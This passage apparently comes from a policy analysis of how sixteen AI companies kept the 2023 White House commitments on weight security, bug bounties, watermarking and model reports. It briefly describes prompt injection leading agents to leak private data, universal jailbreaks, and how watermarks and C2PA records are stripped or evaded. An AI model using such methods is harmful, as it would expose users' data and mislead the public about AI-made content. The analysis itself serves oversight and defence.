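The pledge does not name the attackers whom companies should be able to stop. An "appropriately secure environment" might keep out a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence agency, and these require very different amounts of money and effort. RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably resist:

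- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyists and hackers who attack large numbers of targets at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.
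- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

Each level adds measures to the one before. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and has outsiders review its security. At SL3, it adds an insider-threat programme, requires several people to approve sensitive access, and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, including by posing as insiders. At SL4, it isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, so that copying terabytes becomes very slow.

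The pledge's requirements fall at different points on these levels. A company could restrict access and claim an "appropriately secure environment" with little more than the SL1 measures, but the pledge also calls for an insider-threat programme, which RAND does not include until SL3. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Only Anthropic had documented an insider-threat programme.

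This does not put Anthropic at SL3, which includes dozens of other measures. Anthropic's policy describes the programme as part of its "ASL-2" security standard, which belongs to the company's own scale and is different from RAND's SL2.

The levels also partly address the secrecy defence, because a company could state publicly what kind of attacker it is prepared for, and have an outsider confirm this, without describing its defences. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share some security information, but argues that companies and policymakers need a common understanding of how secure the systems are, because a theft could harm far more people than the company's shareholders. However, a company at a low level would be revealing its weakness, and might reasonably prefer to tell a government privately, at least until it had improved.

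The White House did not have RAND's full report when it wrote the pledge, which fifteen of the sixteen companies signed in 2023. The report's levels are also not ready to serve as a pass mark. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and considers it difficult, even controversial, to judge which real systems meet a given level. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. Even so, using a rough scale would have required the drafters to decide whether the pledge was about petty criminals or states.

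### Outside evidence since the study

None of the assessments of the 2023 commitments tested any company's defences. Even the eight points that companies earned on evidence are based on unverified descriptions, some from 2023. Outsiders could check the defences through the reviews and simulated attacks that RAND recommends, but the pledge does not require an outside check.

Companies' safety frameworks, in which developers such as Anthropic promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous, did not fill this gap at first. In 2024 RAND observed that companies treated security as critical in these frameworks but had not yet defined concrete plans for it.

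The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was more pessimistic. In its response to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, it wrote that most frontier AI labs "remain unprepared" to defend themselves against the most capable states. IST was probably well informed, because it had set up a task force with people from the industry to work towards SL5. But its statement is an opinion about the industry as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any one signatory kept the pledge. Labs that are unprepared for the most capable states also fall short of SL5, but the wording of the pledge requires much less than SL5.

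In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described a more basic weakness. She said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. If that is right, those developers would fail to meet one of the requirements for SL2, which is two levels below the level meant to stop the attackers that worry governments most. Her remark does not identify the companies.

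*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top security level into requirements for AI data centres, where developers have to keep working productively under heavy security. A company's claim to meet such a standard would be specific enough for an auditor to check.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework from model weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes another five levels of protection. The insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The third pledge does not cover these insights, so a company could guard its weights well and still lose knowledge that would help a competitor build a similar model.

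## Bug bounties and reporting by outsiders

In the fourth pledge, companies promised to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. Assessors have reached opposite verdicts on the same programmes, mostly because they disagree about which flaws a bounty has to pay for. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, although the pledge covers them. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI full marks on this pledge.

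### Software flaws and model flaws

A conventional bug bounty pays people for reporting software flaws, which are mistakes in code or configuration that let an attacker do something the owner never allowed, such as reading another customer's data. The finder can usually demonstrate the flaw in a few steps, and an engineer can fix it and check that the fix worked.

A model flaw, such as a weakness to jailbreaks, is harder to demonstrate and correct. The unsafe behaviour comes from the model's training and may appear on one attempt but not the next. Blocking one wording of a jailbreak may also leave many others working. The most serious jailbreaks are universal ones, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

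OpenAI announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023 (*Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program*), three months before it made the White House commitments. The programme's rules, as quoted by TechTarget, put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a verifiable effect on security, on the grounds that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". A researcher could therefore earn a payment for getting ChatGPT to leak another user's data, but not for getting it to explain how to build a weapon.

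Some flaws in AI models lead to ordinary security breaches. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads them may send private data to the attacker. A company that pays for reports of such flaws can truthfully say its bounty covers AI, even if it refuses to pay for reports of most unsafe answers.

A company that included its AI systems in an existing bounty can argue that paying for data leaks from a chatbot is enough to keep the pledge. The phrase "unsafe behaviors" appears only in the other option, setting up a new bounty, contest or prize, and the existing-bounty option does not specify which flaws must qualify. The argument is weak if the pledge is read in light of its purpose. The White House introduces the pledge by noting that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and the red-teaming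 in the first pledge is mostly a search for dangerous behaviour.

### Two tests for the same programmes

Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI failed to meet the pledge because its bug bounty excluded problems with its models. He thought Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met it, but their bounties excluded jailbreaks and cases in which a model helps with misuse, which are among the most obvious examples of unsafe behaviour.

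Wang and colleagues instead asked whether each company had taken either of the two routes in the pledge, and scored the routes separately:

- **A new bounty, contest or prize.** It must reward outsiders for disclosing model vulnerabilities and safety issues, and cover the company's flagship model or AI system. The company must also publish enough for the public to understand the programme and how to take part.
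- **An extended bounty.** The company must have expanded an existing programme to include AI systems, for example by adding parts of its flagship model or new categories of flaw.

The second criterion does not require a bounty to cover unsafe behaviour, so Google and Meta earned the point even though both excluded jailbreaks. Google rewarded attacks specific to generative AI, and Meta had a programme on privacy and security issues that included its language models. Amazon and Adobe also earned the point, and all four companies scored 50%.

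The first criterion is stricter, and OpenAI does not appear to have met it. The researchers cited the April 2023 announcement for both of OpenAI's points, saying the company had expanded its bounty "to include model issues", but the rules quoted by TechTarget nearly contradict this. OpenAI could have changed those rules before the end of 2024, but then the researchers should have cited a later document. On this evidence, Stein-Perlman was right about the programme, and OpenAI should probably not have received the point for a new bounty. Without that point, its total would fall from 83% to 80%, level with Anthropic.

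Anthropic's full marks are much better supported. It ran an invitation-only bounty for model safety issues and expanded it in 2024 to cover universal jailbreaks. Microsoft earned its two points for a new AI bounty and for a bounty on Copilot, its AI assistant, run under the terms of its older programmes. If Stein-Perlman was right that Microsoft excluded jailbreaks, its point for a new bounty is doubtful too, because that criterion requires the bounty to cover safety issues.

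The researchers also treated closed programmes inconsistently. They gave Inflection a point for inviting security researchers to a closed pilot. They gave Cohere none for an invitation-only bounty, because Cohere had published too little for them to judge what the bounty did. The reasons given for the two scores don't show whether Inflection had published more detail.

Eight companies scored zero. Apple had extended its bounty to the cloud computers that process AI requests, but not to the AI systems themselves. Scale AI had offered prizes for difficult exam questions, which were not meant to uncover weaknesses. Palantir's bounty did not mention AI, and Salesforce did not say that its programme covered its AI systems. The researchers found no relevant evidence for IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI.

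The pledge requires only one of the two routes. Inflection could not have earned both points because it had no earlier bounty to extend. If one point is enough, eight of the sixteen signatories kept the pledge, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

### What happened when someone sent in reports

In a review that Wang and colleagues cite, Adam Jones examined companies' procedures for reporting model vulnerabilities as of February 2024 and submitted test reports to see whether they worked. He scored each company out of 20, using both the White House pledge and commitments that companies had made to the British government. He defined model vulnerabilities broadly, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and potential for misuse.

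| Company | Bounty score from Wang and colleagues | Jones's score for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100% | 18 |
| Anthropic | 100% | 13 |
| OpenAI | 100% | 12 |
| Google | 50% | 20 |
| Inflection | 50% | 16 |
| Meta | 50% | 14 |
| Adobe, Amazon | 50% | 6 each |
| Nvidia | 0% | 20 |
| Cohere | 0% | 12 |
| Salesforce | 0% | 9 |
| IBM, Palantir | 0% | 5 each |
| Scale AI | 0% | 4 |
| Stability AI | 0% | 1 |
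| Apple | 0% | Not reviewed; signed later |

Jones scored Google DeepMind separately and gave it 18. He judged most companies' performance poor. A company could have earned 17 points, enough for the top five, by listing a contact email address and answering queries. He found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies could have made an address for outside reports just as easy to find.

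Companies did better on outside reporting of cybersecurity problems than of model flaws. Jones suggested that this was because they had more experience with security reports or took them more seriously. Companies with a single procedure for both kinds of report scored higher.

The two sets of scores agree only loosely. Jones gave companies with full marks for bounties an average of about 14 out of 20, those with half marks about 12, and those with none 8. Nvidia is the biggest exception, because it had an exceptionally clear contact point for model vulnerabilities but Wang and colleagues found no bounty.

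Both results can be right. The pledge is to "incent" reports, and an email address offers no reward, so Nvidia's perfect score from Jones doesn't mean it kept the pledge. But a researcher with an urgent warning may well need a reply more than a payment. Jones's test is better evidence of whether reporting worked in practice, though it was one person's experience at one time, and companies may have improved their procedures since.

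### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who look for model flaws can also get into trouble, because finding a jailbreak requires asking a model for things that the company's usage policy forbids. Longpre and others (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' policies on AI bounties and outside research were unclear and uneven. Wang and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that these policies suppress reporting because researchers may fear legal reprisals. A safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith, would address this fear.

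Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a safe harbour written for those programmes may not clearly protect someone who reports one. A company that narrows its bounty can therefore remove both the payment and the protection.

Wang and colleagues consider the low scores they gave consistent with this argument. But the scores add little support, because neither bounty indicator measures legal protection and two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The White House pledge does not mention a safe harbour, though the British government did when it described good practice for reporting security flaws.

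A few signatories have given researchers some protection. Microsoft applied its existing safe harbour policy to the Copilot bounty. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks and "intentional stress testing" of its service. This permission is useful, but it is weaker than a promise not to sue.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers standard legal language that developers can adopt, designs for flaw bounties and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also recommends a central organisation to pass reports to every affected company, because researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models often tell only one of them.

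Part of that system now exists. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the tool is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to take part.

Another difficulty is that some policies don't mention model flaws at all. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and distinguished those that welcome reports of AI vulnerabilities, those that exclude them or provide no channel, and those that don't mention them. Researchers can at least plan around a clear exclusion, but when a policy doesn't mention model flaws, they have to guess whether the company will treat a report as help or as a breach of its terms.

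### Rewards for model flaws in 2026

OpenAI has largely abandoned its 2023 position that bounties do not suit model safety problems. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The programme covers prompt injection and AI agents that carry out forbidden actions at scale, among other risks. OpenAI had already paid outsiders for 409 vulnerabilities through its older security bounty.

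Jailbreaks remain outside the public safety bounty, but OpenAI runs private programmes for particular harms. According to its invitation to researchers, OpenAI has doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test. The offer covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July 2026, and only GPT-5.6 after that. The biological safety programme began as a temporary campaign and is now ongoing.

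Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At both companies, researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by criteria the researchers cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that no other frontier model developer offers a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

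Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that help hackers. It set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Fable 5 model within days of launch over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel is arguably a better reporting system than the paid one, but it pays nothing, so on its own it would not satisfy a pledge to offer bounties, contests or prizes.

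Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes, so Stein-Perlman's 2024 assessment of both companies still largely holds. Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid programmes are further evidence that developers can run bounties for at least the most dangerous of these flaws.

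The non-disclosure agreements are harder to judge. Some secrecy is necessary until the company has fixed the flaw, but Anthropic's terms for the paid programme forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts and findings. The agreements also do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose models have the same flaw. The developer that receives the report could pass it on through the Frontier Model Forum, but the researcher cannot require it to.

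Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the matter, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But their proposal is fairly modest. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, and could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Conventional software security has long used a similar compromise, usually with an embargo of a few months.

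## Watermarks and records of origin for AI-made content

Wang and colleagues gave their highest average score for any pledge, 92%, to the fifth, which covers marking AI-made sound and pictures. But when journalists posted hundreds of AI-made images and videos on five large social platforms in 2025, the platforms correctly labelled only about a third of them.

Companies pledged to mark content made by their AI systems, to provide a tool for checking whether an item came from those systems, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework for identifying AI-made content. The pledge doesn't cover text, and it doesn't require social networks to show the marks to viewers, although Google, Meta and Microsoft own some of the largest networks.

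### How an embedded watermark works

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe several ways to embed a watermark in an image. One of the simplest works like this:

1. The generator makes the image, which a computer stores as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its colour.
2. Software changes some of those numbers very slightly, for example by altering only the last binary digit. Nobody can see the changes, but together they form a pattern.
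3. A detector that knows the pattern checks whether an image contains it.

Saving the image in a compressed format such as JPEG can destroy this kind of mark, because compression discards fine detail. Other methods hide the pattern in the mathematical components that compression works with, which takes more computing but makes the mark more durable. Developers of diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can also put the pattern in the starting noise. Heavy cropping or editing may still damage these marks.

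A watermark is useful only to people who have the detector. Meta, for example, says it adds an invisible watermark to its images but has not shared the model that detects it, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But if a company publishes its detector, a forger can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

### How a signed provenance record works

A provenance record sits beside the picture, in the part of the file called metadata. Under the C2PA standard, whose records go by the name Content Credentials, the process is roughly as follows:

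1. The generator writes a statement into the metadata that names the tool and says AI made the content.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the content and adds it to the record. Any change to the content would produce a different code.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A checking tool confirms that the signature belongs to a trusted issuer and that the code still matches the content.

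The signature makes it very hard to alter the record unnoticed but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. Social platforms often strip metadata automatically, to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A screenshot loses the record too, because it creates a new file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its record when the journalist used the download button but lost it when he right-clicked and chose "Save as".

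A missing record therefore proves nothing about where a picture came from. Companies can make the system more reliable by using both techniques, since a checker can use a surviving watermark to find a stored copy of the lost record.

### Where the 92% comes from

Fourteen signatories have full marks for this pledge. Eight of them got only vacuous passes: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Inflection told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system.

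The other eight make images, video or audio. The evidence behind their scores varies a good deal:

| Company | Audio | Images or video | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Web app that lets creators sign their files | Content Credentials, supported by Firefly | C2PA's Verify tool, which Adobe developed |
| Amazon | By default, as Nova makes no audio | Watermark on everything from Nova | Detector for its older Titan images; Nova version on the way |
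| Google | SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark | SynthID |
| Meta | AudioSeal, a watermarking technique for speech | Visible marks on photorealistic images | Tools it said it was building |
| Microsoft | Watermark on one voice feature | Provenance records | Verify tool, for images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI | Watermark | Watermark | Tool that estimates whether DALL-E 3 made an image |
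| Stability AI | No evidence found | Content Credentials in its developer service | Content Credentials in its developer service |
| Apple | No evidence found | Stated intention only | No evidence found |

All of these companies except Apple also earned the point for work on shared standards, mostly through C2PA. Six companies therefore scored 100%, Stability AI 75% and Apple 0%, for an average of 84.4%.

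Wang and colleagues report 83.9% instead. The difference of half a percentage point probably comes from the audio point that Amazon received by default. Without that point, the eight companies earned 26 of the 31 points that applied to them, or 83.9%.

The researchers gave the sixteen companies a combined 59 of 64 possible points for this pledge, the highest-scoring one. They gave 33 of those points by default, so more than half don't reflect anything a company did. Without this pledge, the average total score would fall from 53% to 47%.

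Even the 84% needs some care, because the researchers in practice gave credit for a single marked product. The pledge calls for marks on content from "any of their publicly available systems" within scope, which most naturally means all of them, and the researchers' criterion uses nearly the same words. Microsoft earned its audio point for one feature that imitates a person's voice. Adobe earned its point for an app that lets creators choose to sign their work, which is not the same as marking AI-made audio.

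The researchers also looked beyond the flagship model for some companies but apparently not for others. OpenAI's o1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 produce text, so all three companies would have received full marks by default if only their flagship models had counted. The researchers judged them on their other products instead. Yet eight companies did receive full marks by default, and for seven of them the only reason given is that their flagship models don't generate audio or images. For the eighth, Anthropic, the reason given is that it makes no such models. If any of the seven also offered an image generator, the researchers would have missed it.

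### Whether image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and his co-authors, researchers at Maastricht University, tested 50 widely used image generators chosen from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ten came from companies that run their own models, and the rest were apps and web tools built largely on other developers' models.

The researchers made at least two pictures with each system. The first prompt was "A PhD student" and the second asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then read each company's documentation, inspected any available code, and ran tools that look for metadata, C2PA records and the two invisible watermarks they had detectors for.

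The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), but five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Nine systems could put a visible mark on the image, but five of these let users avoid it, for example by paying, so only four (8% of the sample) always applied one.

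The signatories did much better than the industry as a whole. The sample included a system from each of five signatories, and all five had a machine-readable mark:

- ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator used C2PA records.
- Gemini used a watermark and metadata.
- Stability AI's DreamStudio used a watermark.

This supports the high scores that Wang and colleagues gave these companies, at least for images. But Midjourney, Runway and xAI, which never signed the pledge, marked their images too, so the finding doesn't show that the pledge caused the marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies have their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping AI-made pictures out of the training data for new models. Companies have less reason to add a visible mark, because it can put customers off. Of the five signatories' systems, only Firefly had one.

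Watermarks were often missing when someone other than the developer ran the model. Stability AI watermarked images in DreamStudio, but the researchers found no watermark when they used its older Stable Diffusion models through Hugging Face. The pledge may not cover those models, because it applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark, but anyone who wants an unmarked image can still use them. Apps that use a model through the developer's paid API also don't automatically keep the developer's watermark.

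The 38% could be somewhat too low because the researchers could not detect every secret watermark. Some systems also had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. The figure could also be too high because the researchers accepted a company's documentation as evidence even where they couldn't detect the mark. The sample included no product from Meta or Amazon, and the study covered only images, not audio, where the evidence is weaker.

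### Whether platforms show the mark

Social media users don't usually run detectors, so most depend on the platform to read the mark and add a label. In 2025 two news organisations tested whether platforms do this.

Indicator, an online publication that reports on digital deception, ran the larger test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but none of the others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform.

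Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, said that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. In those cases the platform has the information but chooses not to show it to viewers.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test that shows more clearly where the system failed. The Post made one video with Sora and confirmed that the file had a C2PA record naming OpenAI as the issuer. It then posted the video on eight platforms with default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to read.

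One video can't establish a reliable failure rate, but the Post had checked the record beforehand, so the platforms clearly caused the loss. Responsibility is harder to assign for Indicator's 33%, because a missing label could mean the generator never added a mark, the mark was lost along the way, or the platform ignored it.

The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor the C2PA record. OpenAI said it also puts an invisible marker in Sora videos. If that marker is missing from the developer version, OpenAI has probably broken the pledge, because it released the product long after it had a working system for marking content. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides weaker evidence. It reports finding C2PA data only on Sora videos downloaded without the visible logo,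 although OpenAI claimed to add the data to all Sora videos.

If a platform can't or won't read marks, it relies on the person posting the content to disclose that AI made it, and people who want to deceive have no reason to disclose it. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video with a fake recording of Trump berating his cabinet. It had no AI label, and more than three million people viewed it within days.

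### How the best-kept pledge can also be lagging

The two verdicts are compatible because the score measures whether a company has a way of marking content, while the audits measure whether the mark reaches a viewer. A single failure along the way is enough to stop it. In the Post's test, OpenAI put a signed record in the Sora video's file, as the first part of the pledge asks, so Wang and colleagues would have had good reason to give the company a point. But someone who watched the video on any of the eight platforms could not see that record.

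A platform that removes the record hasn't broken the literal wording of the 2023 pledge. But the pledge was meant to let people know when content is AI-made, and a record that platforms routinely delete does little to achieve that. This matters most for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all promised to help develop a framework that users could rely on, sit on C2PA's steering committee, and own platforms that removed the Post's record. Judged by the pledge's purpose, their full marks look too generous. OpenAI has a better excuse for what happened to the video after upload, but not for the unmarked developer version.

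### Labels and detectors in 2026

Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Google was adding C2PA records to its output more consistently than before.

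Some of the remaining failures came from companies using different kinds of mark. Meta's site meta.ai did not seem to add C2PA records, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta AI instead marked its images with a metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they don't check that field. Meta had marked the images and the other platforms were checking for marks, so the main fault was the lack of a shared practice. The third part of the pledge was meant to produce one, and companies could earn the point for that part just by joining the effort.

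David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee who testified to the Senate in 2024, told Indicator that its results showed voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". That goes a little too far if applied to the 2023 pledge, which does not mention labels on platforms. It is a fairer criticism of the platforms' own promises, since all five had said they would label synthetic content.

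Adoption is wide if measured by volume. *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, published by the marketing company MakeInfluence, reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and claims to have labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated. That count doesn't show how many AI-generated videos the platform failed to label.

Progress on checking tools has been slower. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that the detectors for OpenAI's Sora marker and Google's SynthID were not open to the public. The pledge doesn't require the tool to be public, but ordinary users can't check content with an internal one. Google has since built detection into its Gemini chatbot. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Gemini recognised Google-made images every time, even after testers removed the watermarks (presumably the visible ones). It did poorly on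 Sora videos, as expected of a tool designed to recognise Google's own content. OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT could recognise OpenAI's content.

In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of the detectors it found. The thirteen probably include companies that never signed the commitments, since only eight signatories made images or audio at the end of 2024. A checking tool is one of the pledge's clearer requirements, but three years later few companies in the industry seem to offer one that works reliably.

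Governments have begun to replace the voluntary promise with law. By March 2026, California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam had approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into force. The EU's AI Act covers text as well as pictures and sound, and a company that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available" to users, which the pledge did not.

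## Public reports on new models

In the sixth pledge, companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". It is the only one of the eight pledges in which the promise is to publish, so anyone can see that a company has broken it if the company releases a major model and never publishes a report. The third pledge, to guard model weights, is harder to check because a company may be keeping it without saying so.

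Each report should cover the model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses and societal risks, along with the company's safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. According to the White House text, the reports should help users understand the "known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. The text sets no deadline for publishing them.

### Sixteen companies on seven indicators

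Wang and colleagues turned these requirements into seven indicators. The scores run from full marks to less than a third.

| What the company reports | Companies with the point, of 16 | Frontier Model Forum members without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | None |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 | None |
| Limitations | 12 | OpenAI |
| Suitable uses | 12 | OpenAI |
| Societal risks | 7 | Meta, Microsoft |
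| Safety evaluations | 5 | Microsoft |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 | Amazon, Google, Meta |

The evidence supports Wang and colleagues' view that the market rewards companies for reporting capabilities. Adobe got the point for a press release and OpenAI for a launch announcement, and both would surely have published these without any pledge.

Something similar probably explains the 15 points for unsuitable uses. Nine of them are based on terms of service, usage policies, licences and similar documents, not on a report about the model. Companies have their own legal reasons to write these documents, which let them refuse or cut off customers who misuse their products. Publishing a poor result on a test for bias or jailbreaks brings no such benefit and may put customers off. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three points in the bottom rows of the table.

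Ten companies had published safety evaluations, but only five earned the point for them. To earn it, a company had to report tests for severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and not just for toxic language and bias. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety results, but none on weapons. Apple had published some too, and the reason given for its zero describes them without saying why they fell short.

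Companies pledged to report "the safety evaluations conducted". A company that never tested its model for help with weapons has no such results to report. That failure belongs under the red-teaming pledge, where Wang and colleagues had already deducted a point for it. The zero is fair if the company ran the tests and withheld the results, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it ran them.

OpenAI's score on limitations seems too low. The researchers did not give the company the point because the system card for o1 lacked a "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations, although their criterion requires only that the limitations be specific to the model. They gave Cohere the point for listing the languages its model supports, and they gave it to Google for a short section at the end of a technical report.

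The scoring may have been more lenient toward OpenAI on societal risks. OpenAI got the point for assessing weapons risks and the model's effect on different occupations. Meta's card for Llama 3.3 covered weapons, hacking and child safety, but Meta got no credit because the card did not discuss bias.

### Describing a test and reporting its result

Anthropic is the only company with all seven points. Its addendum on Claude 3.5 includes red-teaming results and results on hacking, autonomous replication and adaptation, and discrimination. Three of the seven points, for limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses, come from the model card for the earlier Claude 3 models.

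Google received six points. Its technical report on Gemini describes three types of external testing but gives no results from them. Amazon, Apple and Meta also described their adversarial testing without reporting what it found. The companies pledged to report "the results", so describing the methods does not meet the commitment.

Google has also described its methods in a 28-page company-wide account filed with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Asked how it tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development, Google answers that it runs evaluations, which focus mainly on known risks. The account is useful background on company policy, but it doesn't show how any particular model performed.

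The pledge's exception for details too dangerous to publish hardly justifies withholding every result. A company can report how often attacks succeeded without publishing the prompts that worked. IBM and Nvidia both published red-teaming results, though neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

The scores cover reports that companies had published by the end of 2024. The main disputes in spring 2025 were about models that had no report when they came out.

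Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, free of charge and without any information on safety testing, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the word "safety" did not appear once in Google's announcement. Over the next three weeks, Google gave several different replies:

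- On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through testing before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming".
- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".
- When the card came out, dated 16 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

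The first reply treats the report as owed but late, and the second implies that Google did not yet owe one.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in the original Fortune article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the pledge "almost certainly" covered the model. Google had called the model its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". By that description, the model met both versions of the scope clause. The July version compares a new model with the industry frontier, and the September version compares it with the company's own best.

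The defence that the model was "experimental" fails because the pledge applies to "public releases", with no exception for experimental ones, and anybody could use this model.

Google seems to have failed to serve the purpose of the pledge, though the case that it broke the wording is weaker. Its best defence is that the pledge has no deadline. It published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, which may be enough on a literal reading. But the reports' stated purpose is to help people understand the systems they use, and people used the model for those 22 days without one. The introduction to the July document, though not itself one of the pledges, also describes publishing test results as part of making products safe before release, which suggests that the White House expected the reports by then.

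The card was only six pages long, too short to settle the matter. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its information on safety evaluations "meager". According to Dataconomy, AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments because the card gave so little information and came so late.

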